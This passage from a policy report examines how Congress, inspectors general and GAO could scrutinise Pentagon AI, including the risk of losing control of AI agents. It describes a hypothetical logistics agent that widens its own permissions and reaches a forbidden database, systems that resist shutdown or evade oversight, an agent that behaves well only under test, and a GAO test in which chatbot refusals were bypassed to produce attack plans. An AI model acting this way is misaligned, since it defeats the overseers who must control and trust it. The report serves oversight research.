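The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the section 1535 committee. The other named members include the second-ranking officers of the military services, four under secretaries and the department's chief AI officer. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* calls them "top brass". The Secretary may add representatives of innovation centers, who could include someone from a university. But section 1535 guarantees no seat to an outside scientist or to the department's director of operational test and evaluation,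 whose job is to judge independently whether weapons work.

A good argument for this membership is that these officials can see any record they need and can change policy the next day. An outside panel might spend months trying to get the spare-parts agent's logs, while the Deputy Secretary could have them the same day. Two of the three officials who can give the department's science board a task are also on the committee, so the committee could easily order an independent study of the override problem.

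But these officials are also responsible for deploying AI quickly. If they found that operators can't reliably stop an agent, they would be criticizing their own programs, and the Deputy Secretary would be sending Congress a criticism of his own department. Officials sometimes write candid reports about themselves. Congress can't easily tell whether this is one of them, though it did require the unclassified part to be public.

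The committee may also lack the staff to answer a hard technical question. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law gave it no dedicated staff or budget, and they worry that busy principals will send subordinates who draft something acceptable and postpone disagreements. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI could help, but it had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

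Officials may also be tempted to let a chatbot write the report. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and one of the under secretaries on the committee's list, has said that AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Rogelberg. That is probably fine for a routine report, such as an annual count of spare engines, but a report on whether people can override AI deserves more than five hours of attention.

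Congress ordered a separate assessment in section 1533 of the same act, with even later deadlines. A team of officials has until June 2027 to produce a standard way to assess the department's AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a powerful agent used by 40 logistics planners would not qualify. Unlike the steering committee, the team must brief Congress as it reaches its milestones.

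### Two studies by outsiders

Congress has also ordered studies that independent researchers ended up writing. The defense act for fiscal year 2019, signed in August 2018, told the Pentagon's senior AI official to study the state of the technology and what the department needed from it. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's main AI office, asked RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the military, to review the Pentagon's readiness. Danielle Tarraf and colleagues at RAND published *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* in December 2019.

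RAND found that the center lacked the authority and resources to do its job, and that methods for testing AI fell far short of guaranteeing safety in critical uses. JASON had told the department the same thing about testing two years earlier. RAND depends on Pentagon contracts but still criticized the department. The published report gave Congress an outside judgment to compare with the department's own.

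RAND still answered the question it was given, which was whether the Pentagon was well placed to adopt AI. Its independence made the answer more believable but did not broaden it to cover loss of control.

A closer parallel is a study of the environmental effects of nuclear war by the National Academies, the private institution that Congress chartered to advise the government on science. Congress ordered the study in the defense act for fiscal year 2021 and included the possibility that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet and ruin harvests. Nobody has observed such a catastrophe or a loss of control over AI, so researchers must judge both from models and fragments of evidence. Military planners also have little reason to ask about these environmental effects, because the answer might make the weapons less usable.

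The Academies pick their own panels, and FACA forbids agencies to use advice from a panel that officials managed or controlled. The Academies' studies are therefore about as independent as a government study can be. But the Academies did not publish *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* until June 2025, nearly four and a half years after the act became law on January 1, 2021. Though the physics of smoke changed little in that time, a panel on AI agents that worked at the same pace would report on systems the department had already retired.

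RAND took 16 months, which suggests that an outside study need not take four years. For a study of loss of control, Congress would probably do best to name an independent organization in the law, as it did with the Academies, and ask it for an early interim answer to a narrow question, such as whether operators can shut down the agents now in use.

### Money that waits for a review

A department may still delay a study it doesn't want. Congress can discourage this by forbidding the department to spend a particular sum until the study is done. It has done so with JASON, blocking some nuclear funding until the group completed its review.

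When Congress withholds money until a study is done, even a program office that would never have asked for outside scrutiny has a reason to place the task order, arrange the briefings and press for a finished report. Suppose Congress withheld a tenth of the budget for the spare-parts agent until JASON had reviewed the agent's access to databases. The logistics command, which earlier decided that the board's members didn't need the logs, would probably let JASON's members see them.

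A condition like this often requires only that the review take place. If JASON reported that the agent is hard to control, the money would still be released unless Congress had required a favorable finding or chose to act on the unfavorable one. Requiring a favorable finding would usually be a mistake, because everyone whose salary depended on the answer would put heavy pressure on the reviewers. It is better to let the reviewers say what they think and leave the decision to elected officials.

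The agency also writes the task order and might frame the question so narrowly that an awkward answer is unlikely. Congress would have to check that JASON can still accept new orders before writing such a condition.

### The bills for fiscal year 2027

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the next defense bill by mid-October 2026. There was no final text yet.

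Both versions covered AI at length. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee included programs for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and for deploying new models rapidly. The incident program could matter for loss of control if its definition of an incident covered an agent that gives itself forbidden access. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee wrote detailed rules for autonomous weapons that emphasize human judgment, while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Those rules would do little about agents that do other work, such as ordering tires.

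The most direct proposal came from Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina in June. Her text, which the U.S. House of Representatives posted as *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would require the Secretary to review catastrophic risks from the department's use of advanced AI. It explains "loss of control" as including systems that "resist shutdown or evade oversight" and that no one can reliably contain, so a brief discussion of an off switch would not satisfy it. The report would be due 180 days after the bill became law, with an unclassified summary 30 days later.

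Foushee's amendment asked for much more than a study. The Secretary would have to set criteria for deciding that a system poses an unacceptable risk to human control, and the department could not spend money on any system judged to pose such a risk. A further clause would ban systems that could, through foreseeable use or modification, try to resist shutdown or deceive the people in charge without authorization, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The amendment would apply to any model whose training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

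Read literally, that might rule out most of the capable models the Pentagon has bought, since a determined tester can usually get such a model to deceive someone. Supporters could reply that a department shouldn't run software it can't reliably stop, and that a review with no consequences would be ignored. But the study would have had a better chance of passing alone, because a lawmaker who only wanted to learn about the danger also had to vote for the ban.

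A second *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), from Representative Pat Harrigan, also of North Carolina, would instead create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The initiative would include wargames, plans for an acute crisis and yearly reports to Congress. The office would study capabilities such as strategic deception, and generals and admirals would learn about the problems of aligning and controlling AI. Much of the text concerns China, and one clause is about whether the department should build AGI itself.

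Harrigan's version resembles a standing mandate more than a single study. The office could follow a new danger from year to year and recommend laws to Congress without a lawmaker having to think of each question first. The proposal would amend the same section of the 2019 act that led to the RAND review. Like Foushee's, however, it would leave the department to examine itself.

Neither filing is evidence that the House agreed. Members send the Rules Committee far more amendments than it allows onto the floor, and Foushee's was number 1143. It is unclear whether either proposal is in the bill the House passed. The filings do show that by June 2026 at least one member of Congress knew how to ask about loss of control in plain words.

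### Can an adviser suggest the question?

Congress can order a study that a sponsor refuses to request, but only if someone in Congress thinks of the question. The people most likely to think of it may be inside a cleared advisory body, where they can see records that lawmakers have never seen.

Lawmakers are free to ask advisers what they should worry about. A committee can invite a scientist to testify, and its staff can call one. A scientist can also make the first approach, as Gordon MacDonald did with his newspaper article on carbon dioxide in 1979.

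The board member in the spare-parts example would have a harder time. Federal law restricts the use of public money to lobby Congress, so she could not have the board's staff draft a bill. She could write to her senator as a private citizen and propose a study of whether military AI agents widen their own permissions. But she could not mention what she saw in the classified records, so little would distinguish her letter from the others the senator received.

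Some committee staff have clearances and could legally hear the full account. But a clearance alone does not entitle them to it, and the department would normally decide what to share and who may share it. An adviser who went around her sponsor would also risk her place on the board, even if she broke no rule.

She could also be too late. The House and Senate committees wrote their fiscal 2027 bills in May and June 2026. If she had noticed the odd log entries that October, she would have needed a late amendment or a friendly negotiator. Otherwise, the next chance was the fiscal 2028 bill, which might become law in December 2027 and produce a report a year later. To get a faster answer, she would have to find a lawmaker willing to write a letter, as Banks did, or to ask Congress's auditors to investigate.

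## Inspectors general and auditors who choose their own inquiries

The Pentagon also has its own investigator, an inspector general who does not have to wait for Congress. The inspector general's office mostly looks for dishonest contractors, wasted money and misconduct by officials. Congress created the post in 1982, and the law describes its work broadly enough to cover an AI agent that uses a database without permission.

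If the board member in the spare-parts example took her log entries to the inspector general, the office could open an inquiry even if the under secretary never answered her note.

### What the Inspector General Act allows

The Inspector General Act of 1978, now in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, directs the Pentagon's inspector general to "initiate, conduct, and supervise" whatever audits and investigations the inspector general considers appropriate. An agency head normally may not prevent an inspector general from starting or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena (a legal order to produce evidence). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, described this rule and its exceptions in *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009).

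The act also entitles inspectors general to timely access to their agency's records. In the example, the logistics command told the board's members that they didn't need the agent's activity logs, an answer it could not normally give an inspector general's staff.

Inspectors general can also compel companies to cooperate, while an advisory board can only ask. Any inspector general can subpoena documents from outside the government, such as the vendor's training records, and the Pentagon's inspector general can also summon witnesses. An engineer who had trained the agent might have to testify about which behavior the company rewarded. If the engineer refused, a federal court could order the testimony. That inspector general must notify the Attorney General seven days before summoning a witness, and must use other means to question federal employees. A vendor could still fight a subpoena in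 court for months.

The office has its own general counsel, whose only client is the inspector general, so the department's lawyers don't decide how far an inquiry may go. Congress also gives the office its own budget, which is not tied to particular questions.

The board member would have some protection if she came forward. The inspector general may not reveal an employee's identity without consent unless disclosure is unavoidable, and managers may not punish an employee for a complaint unless the employee knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true. Outside members of defense boards usually serve as part-time government employees, so these rules probably cover her. It is less clear whether they would protect her seat at its annual renewal. But she could give cleared investigators the full classified account, which she couldn't give to a newspaper or send privately to her senator.

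Under the U.S. Code, staff and contractors of four defense intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, can use a separate procedure to report an "urgent concern" that they want Congress to hear about. A logistics command isn't one of the four. If the National Security Agency had been running the agent, one of its contractors could have used this procedure.

Inspectors general report on their work twice a year, and the agency head passes the reports to Congress. They report particularly serious problems immediately to the agency head, who must send the report to Congress within seven days and may attach comments. An inspector general can't order anyone to switch off an AI agent. The Secretary of Defense only has to forward the report, whereas the Energy Secretary has to answer the nuclear safety board's advice.

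### When the Secretary can stop an inquiry

The Pentagon's inspector general is less independent when an inquiry involves secrets. The Secretary has "authority, direction, and control" over any audit or investigation that requires information about these subjects:

- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence
- counterintelligence
- criminal investigations related to national security that other parts of the department are conducting
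- anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

The Secretary may forbid the inspector general to start or finish such an inquiry, see the information, or issue a subpoena, but only after determining that national security interests make it necessary. PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Inspector General*, a summary of the law updated in September 2026, describes the same power, so Congress does not seem to have narrowed it recently.

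The Secretary can most easily use this power to stop inquiries into the AI systems whose failure could do the most damage. An audit of an agent that orders tires for bases in Kansas would probably be safe, but an audit of the agent's delivery plans for a coming war might not be. An audit of how Claude helped rank targets in Iran would almost certainly need access to operational plans, so the Secretary could stop it.

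However, a Secretary can't lawfully use the power without telling Congress. The inspector general must notify the armed services and oversight committees within 30 days, and the Secretary then has 30 days to send them the reasons. Sixty days is a long time to wait for an explanation while an AI agent is still running. According to GAO's 2009 account, the Director of the CIA has a similar power but must give Congress the reasons within seven days. Even the Pentagon's slower procedure is better than what an advisory board gets, since an under secretary who ignores a board member's question doesn't have to explain why to anyone.

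It is hard to tell how often secretaries have used the power. After a hearing in March 2009, lawmakers asked GAO how often agency heads had used such provisions, which then covered six agencies and, under a separate law, the CIA. GAO's summary of its reply explains the provisions but gives no count. No case of a defense secretary using the power is publicly known, but the notices to Congress don't have to be public. A secretary might also informally persuade an inspector general to drop a subject, in which case Congress would receive no notice.

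One recent inquiry suggests that the power is not an automatic veto. In 2025 the inspector general's office investigated Secretary Hegseth for sending details of a coming strike on Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app. The inquiry directly concerned a sensitive operational plan, and Hegseth declined to be interviewed, but the office finished its work and published a report that December, finding that he had broken department rules. However, two senators had asked for the investigation, and stopping an inquiry into his own conduct would have hurt him politically. A secretary could much more easily stop an audit of an obscure logistics program.

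### The dismissals of January 2025

An acting inspector general opened the Signal inquiry because President Trump had dismissed the Pentagon's confirmed inspector general, Robert Storch, on January 24, 2025. Storch was one of about 17 inspectors general dismissed that day.

A president may remove an inspector general for almost any reason, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and explain the decision. In 2022 Congress began requiring detailed reasons specific to each case. The emails dismissing inspectors general in January 2025 cited changing priorities and took effect at once.

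Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington found that the dismissals had violated the act. She declined to reinstate the plaintiffs, partly because the president could send Congress the required notice, wait 30 days and dismiss them again.

An inspector general's legal protection against removal therefore seems to amount to a month's delay and an explanation, and in this case a court did not restore even those. One defense of such weak protection is that voters hold the president responsible for the executive branch, so the president should be able to replace its senior officials. But an inspector general considering an audit of an AI program the president favors has to weigh the risk of being removed as Storch was.

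Nothing suggests that AI played a part in these dismissals. The offices stayed open. Auditors kept working at the Pentagon, and the Signal report shows that an acting inspector general could still publish a finding the Secretary disliked. But a president can weaken this kind of watchdog without changing its mandate, as with the empty seats on the nuclear safety board.

### Auditors who work for Congress

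GAO is harder for a president to influence because it belongs to the legislative branch. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can begin the removal process, by impeachment or joint resolution. But the president nominates the comptroller general, and in November 2026 GAO had only an acting head, Orice Brown.

According to GAO, the 1921 law that created the agency required it to investigate "all matters related to the use of public funds". The comptroller general can start an evaluation without a request, so in principle GAO could choose to examine whether the Pentagon can control its AI agents.

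In practice, GAO rarely has room to choose. About 95 percent of its work comes from Congress, roughly half required by law or similar mandates and half requested by committee leaders (GAO, 2025). The other 5 percent or so includes work that GAO starts itself. GAO issued 663 products in fiscal year 2026. If the same share applied to products, which is a rough guess, about 33 did not come from Congress, and those would have been spread across the whole federal government.

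GAO might pursue more of its own questions if Congress sent it fewer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reforming GAO for the Twenty-First Century* proposes that Congress cut low-value mandates and let the comptroller general decline some requests. This might free staff to look for neglected dangers, though lawmakers may not want to lose the right to an answer.

GAO can also have trouble getting records. In September 2026 it reported on the access that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, had to computer systems at six agencies. According to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), agencies withheld records that the auditors needed, and two questioned GAO's authority to investigate at all. As a result, GAO couldn't establish how much access the team had or whether it had followed security rules. A command that didn't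 want auditors to see an AI agent's logs could also try withholding them or questioning GAO's authority.

### Ten Pentagon AI projects

In October 2026 GAO published two reports with the main title *Artificial Intelligence*, and both are useful tests of what auditors can do. The one dated October 14 reviews the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" program, which is supposed to make AI systems safe and trustworthy while speeding up their adoption.

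The subject of this audit came from nonbinding language in a Senate committee's report on the fiscal year 2025 defense bill, not from GAO itself. The audit began in September 2024 and took just over two years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on a website that covers AI.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the military services and two intelligence agencies, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included target recognition software and at least one project that used AI agents. GAO received the answers between June and August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

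| Question about the project | Answers from the ten officials |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Would someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three didn't know |
| Had the office set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | Nine yes |
| Did any of the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four no |

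The finding most relevant to loss of control is that three officials didn't know about monitoring. If no one monitors an agent after deployment, it could gradually widen its own permissions for months. However, NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says some of the projects were at an early stage, so an official may not have reached that decision yet. Ten hand-picked projects also can't show how common the problem is among the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026.

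GAO also found problems in the central program. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting its duties or how often it should meet. Officials in four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during that gap. By April 2026, 29 of the program's 64 planned lines of work were unfinished.

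In the survey that Bot Mutiny describes, the Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that companies' proprietary models gave it too little information about their data and algorithms. Both problems are especially relevant to cleared advisers. They would make a misaligned system harder to notice, and the board member in the spare-parts example lacks the same kinds of access.

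GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address its staff shortage. The department agreed by email. NPR reported that, as of October 22, the department had not done either.

The review therefore covered issues close to loss of control, but not loss of control itself. GAO asked whether officials had a system for managing AI responsibly and found that parts of it were missing. It did not test whether anyone could stop an agent that was trying to avoid being stopped, and the committee had not asked it to.

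### Four chatbots

Two days later GAO finished *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on a covert test of commercial chatbots, which it released to the public on November 18. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire had asked GAO to investigate how people could misuse AI.

After talking to experts, GAO's investigators chose two imaginary crimes, a bombing with mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. They randomly assigned two of the four most-used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to each crime. All four initially refused, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques, and each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts and judged them feasible.

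The result was alarming, but the investigators ran the test once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), so it can't show how often such an attempt would succeed. GAO noted that the information was not new, though the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. The companies said they had improved their safeguards since the spring.

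This was also a test of misuse, and a chatbot that passed it could still be misaligned.

The audit's method is more promising than its subject. According to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026. That is less than half the time the Responsible AI review took. One likely reason is that the investigators could test products anyone can buy, so they didn't need an agency's permission.

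GAO could study loss of control in a similar way. It could set up a commercial agent like the one the logistics command uses, give it a mock delivery job, and leave a forbidden database within reach. If the agent opened the database, investigators could revoke its access and see whether it found another way in. They would learn about the model but not how the command had configured it on a secret network. Still, they would have good evidence to support a request for the real logs.

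Hassan's response also shows an advantage of answering a lawmaker's question. She was due to lead the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and promised that one of its first hearings would be on AI risks. A report that GAO had started on its own might not have had a senator ready to act on it.

### What the Pentagon's inspector general has examined

In 2020, the Pentagon's inspector general also audited how the department governed its AI work and protected its AI data. The audit found that the central AI office still lacked some basic rules, such as a guide to which AI information to classify, and that some military offices and contractors had neglected ordinary security measures such as strong passwords. In 2022 the office reported on how officials managed the contracts for Project Maven, which uses AI to analyze images and video.

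These were useful subjects for an inspector general, but neither concerned loss of control. An AI system with excellent passwords and a well-run contract could still hide its failures from the people in charge. The office has no known published work on that danger, though it may have studied it in secret, since it audits many classified programs.

The law requires the inspector general to monitor what the department does in response to GAO's audits. The office could therefore ask in 2027, without a request from anyone, whether the Responsible AI council has a charter, and then whether the three officials who didn't know about monitoring have since learned of it.

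### Auditing without a rule

Auditors usually compare what an agency did with what a law, regulation or policy required. This works well for finding an unpaid bill or a missing signature, but much less well for finding a danger that no rule covers.

The spare-parts agent illustrates the difference. It broke an access rule by using a forbidden database, and an auditor could report that within weeks. Finding out whether the agent had learned to widen its own permissions would take research. Even if the answer were probably yes, no regulation states how strong the evidence must be before the command has to switch the agent off, so the auditor might recommend only a better password policy.

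The department and the president have both set general rules about control. In February 2020 the department adopted the principle that its AI should be "governable", meaning that people can detect unintended behavior and deactivate a system that shows it. The president's June 2026 memorandum also requires AI in national security to be controllable. An auditor has to decide what counts as adequate proof before saying whether a command met either requirement. For example, the auditor would have to decide whether an off switch that worked in last year's demonstration is enough.

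Auditors who compare the department with its own standards are also relying on rules that the department can change. The Secretary's January 2026 strategy, for example, redefined Responsible AI to favor models without company usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. Some of the department's standards are weak to begin with. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that the Responsible AI tenets were in a memo and were "not a department instruction".

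Auditors can bring in experts when they have no accepted criteria to apply. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) reports that no widely accepted criteria exist for judging what generative AI can do in cyberattack or defense. GAO instead met for several days with experts from government, companies and universities. The report presents 16 options for policymakers, including a requirement that a person approve consequential actions by AI, and a simpler backup that could take over if an AI system failed. Its summary names no lawmaker who asked for the work, so GAO may have started it on its own initiative.

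Auditors can also help write standards that later auditors could apply. GAO developed a framework of practices for accountable AI, covering design, development, deployment and monitoring, and then recommended that the Pentagon use such practices. When GAO closed the recommendation, it recorded that the department had included the framework's principles in its 2023 AI strategy. Writing standards is a slow way to deal with a new danger, and auditors who grade an agency against their own ideas should expect some argument about whether those ideas are right.

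The most useful approach for loss of control is probably to check whether the agency looked for the danger. GAO did something like this with privacy. A panel of experts listed AI's privacy risks, and GAO compared the list with the White House budget office's guidance to agencies. GAO then recommended that the office address the gaps, without having to work out how likely each harm was.

A panel might list ways a command could lose control of AI agents, such as by relying on one that behaves well only during tests. Auditors would then check whether the command had considered each possibility, who was responsible for it and what they had done. If no one was responsible and nothing had been done, that would be a serious finding even if experts disagreed about how dangerous the agent was.

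An agency can pass this kind of audit with paperwork alone. Nine of the ten offices in GAO's survey had an oversight body in their guidance or had started to create one, but three officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system. A command could add a paragraph on loss of control to its plans and change nothing else. Auditors can make this harder by asking to watch operators shut the agent down.

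They would still need people who understand how such agents fail, since most auditors are trained in accounting, law or program management. The inspector general may hire outside experts, so the board member could be more useful in that role than on her own board. She would ask for the same logs, but on behalf of an office that the logistics command can't normally refuse.

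## Would defense sponsors accept unrequested warnings?

An inspector general can get the spare-parts agent's logs, but the under secretary still decides what to do about them. If defense officials usually punish people who bring them unrequested bad news, a board that used a self-tasking power might not keep it for long. Pessimists can point to four bodies that a president, Congress or a department closed or cut, but in most of those cases the advice probably had less to do with the decision than the bodies' defenders believed.

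### Nixon's scientists and Congress's technology office

President Eisenhower brought the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists, into the White House in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite. The committee advised him and his successors on weapons, arms control and, later, civilian technology. In 1969 the Nixon White House asked a panel led by Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist on the committee, to review the supersonic transport, a passenger jet that the government was paying Boeing to develop. The panel advised the government to stop funding it. Nixon continued the program anyway, and the White House kept the report confidential.

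In 1970 Garwin testified against the aircraft in Congress, relying on public information. Congress stopped funding it the next year. Other scientists with ties to the committee had publicly opposed Nixon's plan for missile defense. In January 1973, soon after his reelection, Nixon accepted the members' resignations, named no successors and moved to abolish the White House science office. His official explanation was that federal departments now had their own strong research staffs and that the president's office should be smaller. Many scientists thought he was getting rid of critics.

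Both explanations are probably true. Nixon was trimming his whole executive office, but a part-time committee cost so little that saving money alone doesn't explain why it ended. However, the White House had asked for the review of the aircraft, but not for one of its own advisers to oppose the president's program before Congress. The case is therefore a good guide to how a sponsor treats a public fight, but we can learn little from it about how a sponsor would treat an unrequested study delivered in private.

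Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it. OTA had limited self-tasking authority because its director could start a study after consulting a board of 12 lawmakers, half from each party, but congressional committees requested most of its work. In 1984, OTA angered the Pentagon with a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defense against nuclear missiles was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon's missile defense office wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA stood by it after having outside experts review it.

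Congress closed the office in 1995. A new Republican majority had promised to shrink Congress's own budget, and the office cost about $22 million a year. Its critics argued that other agencies could do the same work and that its reports often came too late to influence a vote. Some Republicans defended it, and at one point the House voted to keep a smaller version. Its supporters suspected that the missile defense studies had made it lasting enemies.

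Those studies may have lost the office some support, but retaliation is an unlikely reason for closing it 11 years later, and the budget promise is enough to explain the closure. It matters more that the Pentagon could complain about the office but couldn't close it, because it belonged to Congress.

### The hacking board and the testing office

The Department of Homeland Security's Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, investigated major hacks much as crash investigators study air accidents. Its 20 members, from government and industry, had completed three investigations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. By January 2025 they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telephone networks.

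On January 20, 2025, the acting secretary of the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships on its advisory committees. In a memo quoted in Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025), he promised that future committees would focus on protecting the homeland and invited the departing members to reapply. Representative Mark Green, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, said new leaders should be free to decide the board's future. A former official from Trump's first term said such changes were common.

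*DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a blog post by someone who had served on or worked with two of the department's committees, called the move "based solely on politics" and predicted that the new committees would be agreeable. That may be right, but the memo was so broad that it probably wasn't aimed at the board's findings. The board was also investigating Chinese hackers and telephone companies, not the department that dismissed it.

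The inquiry ended anyway. In May 2025 four Democratic senators described it in a letter as "effectively terminated" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). The department had said it would bring the board back "at the right time". Lawmakers were still proposing bodies of this kind in the fall of 2026. Senator Ed Markey's version would investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, 2026). A second, bipartisan proposal would create a board covering both cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

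The fourth case is the closest to military AI. Congress created the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation in 1983 because many lawmakers did not trust the military services to judge their own weapons. Its director reports to Congress every year on which systems work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth cut the staff by about half. He said a review had found redundant work and the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Critics noted that the office had recently decided to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the president's planned missile defense system.

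A former senior official who had worked on military AI defended part of the decision in Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*. The official argued that the services do the first round of testing and care more than a Pentagon office does about software that could hurt their own people. The official also agreed that there was waste to cut, but thought the leadership was "probably implementing it in the dumbest way possible".

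The cut seems to reflect a general impatience with anything that slows a program down; no public evidence ties it to one unwelcome test result. That impatience is still a concern for loss of control, because checking whether people can stop an AI agent also takes time.

### Two warnings that worked

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND for help in choosing overseas bases for its bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician who took on the job, thought the more important question was whether the bombers would survive a surprise attack on those bases. RAND had Air Force money that was not tied to a narrow question, so he and his colleagues could spend about two years studying the bombers' vulnerability. They found that a modest Soviet strike could destroy most of the bombers on the ground. They proposed keeping the aircraft in the United States and using foreign bases mainly to refuel them, which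 would also be cheaper.

The RAND team gave about 90 briefings, some of them to skeptical officers, and by late 1953 the Air Force had accepted the main recommendations. Some commanders already wanted to depend less on foreign bases, which may have helped. Still, the Air Force kept funding RAND after asking where to put its bases and being warned that its whole force was vulnerable.

The second case was about control of nuclear weapons. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited NATO bases in Europe with members of the congressional committee on atomic energy. At one base he found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with a single young American sentry to stop anyone from taking off with them. Agnew took the problem to engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, who built a coded lock. Some officers objected that a lock might fail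 in wartime. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in NATO's European forces.

Neither warning completely surprised its recipient, and both had powerful supporters. Each also came with a remedy that let the sponsor keep what it valued, which was bombers for the Air Force and bombs for NATO.

### How famous cases mislead

People remember the science committee and the technology office because a president or Congress got rid of them. For decades the federal government has had roughly a thousand advisory committees at a time, and most never make the news. The reactor safety committee, for example, has reported that the NRC accepts most of its advice.

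Successful unrequested warnings are especially easy to miss. If a board member mentions a worry informally and the under secretary likes the idea, she signs a memo, and the archive then holds an ordinary requested study. Some successes are also secret. Failures can be missing from the record too, because an official who ignores a note leaves historians less to write about than one who closes an office. The missing cases could therefore make sponsors seem either less or more receptive than they are.

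No one can calculate an acceptance rate from records like these, but the famous cases show that a body can lose its members or staff for reasons unrelated to its findings, as JASON nearly did in 2019. A new administration or a budget fight is probably a greater threat to an advisory body than an official who retaliates for one report.

### What national security officials said in 2026

The best recent evidence about officials' views on AI is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, funded the survey and was a partner in the project. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people. Of these, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, and just under half of that group had worked at the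 Pentagon.

The researchers sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered each person $150. They collected answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026. They acknowledge that this recruitment method may overrepresent people who already consider AI an important policy issue. That seems likely, since 85 percent of respondents worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs.

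The respondents' median estimate was a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15 to 75 percent. Twenty-six percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people by 2050. Of the 56 who gave definite answers about both the likelihood of such a catastrophe and the most risk society should accept, 61 percent put the likelihood at or above the limit they had given.

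The wording of the control question matters, and the Institute for Security and Technology did not publish the full questionnaire with its results. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes the scenario as AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it". OpenAI's September incident arguably counts as AI operating outside human control, but staff soon regained it. A respondent thinking of such a temporary loss could reasonably give a much higher probability. The press release also misreports the median probability respondents gave, 33 percent, as the share of respondents who expected the scenario to occur.

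A smaller group of 42, mostly cybersecurity experts, judged whether operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. None were highly confident, 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 48 percent thought it depended entirely on how the system was built. All 42 answered before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21.

An official can believe in a danger without wanting an outside board to investigate it in her own program. The published results don't cover whether officials would accept a study they hadn't requested, give its authors access to records, or answer it in writing. Many of the respondents had left government and had no program to protect. All of them answered confidentially, so they risked nothing by admitting to a worry.

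An official can also believe the risk is real and still prefer speed. In the same survey, 29 percent leaned toward speed, 32 percent leaned toward safety, and 38 percent wanted a balance. One respondent complained that leaders had already focused too much on risk. Another official might put the chance of losing control at 33 percent and still conclude that the United States should build advanced AI before China does.

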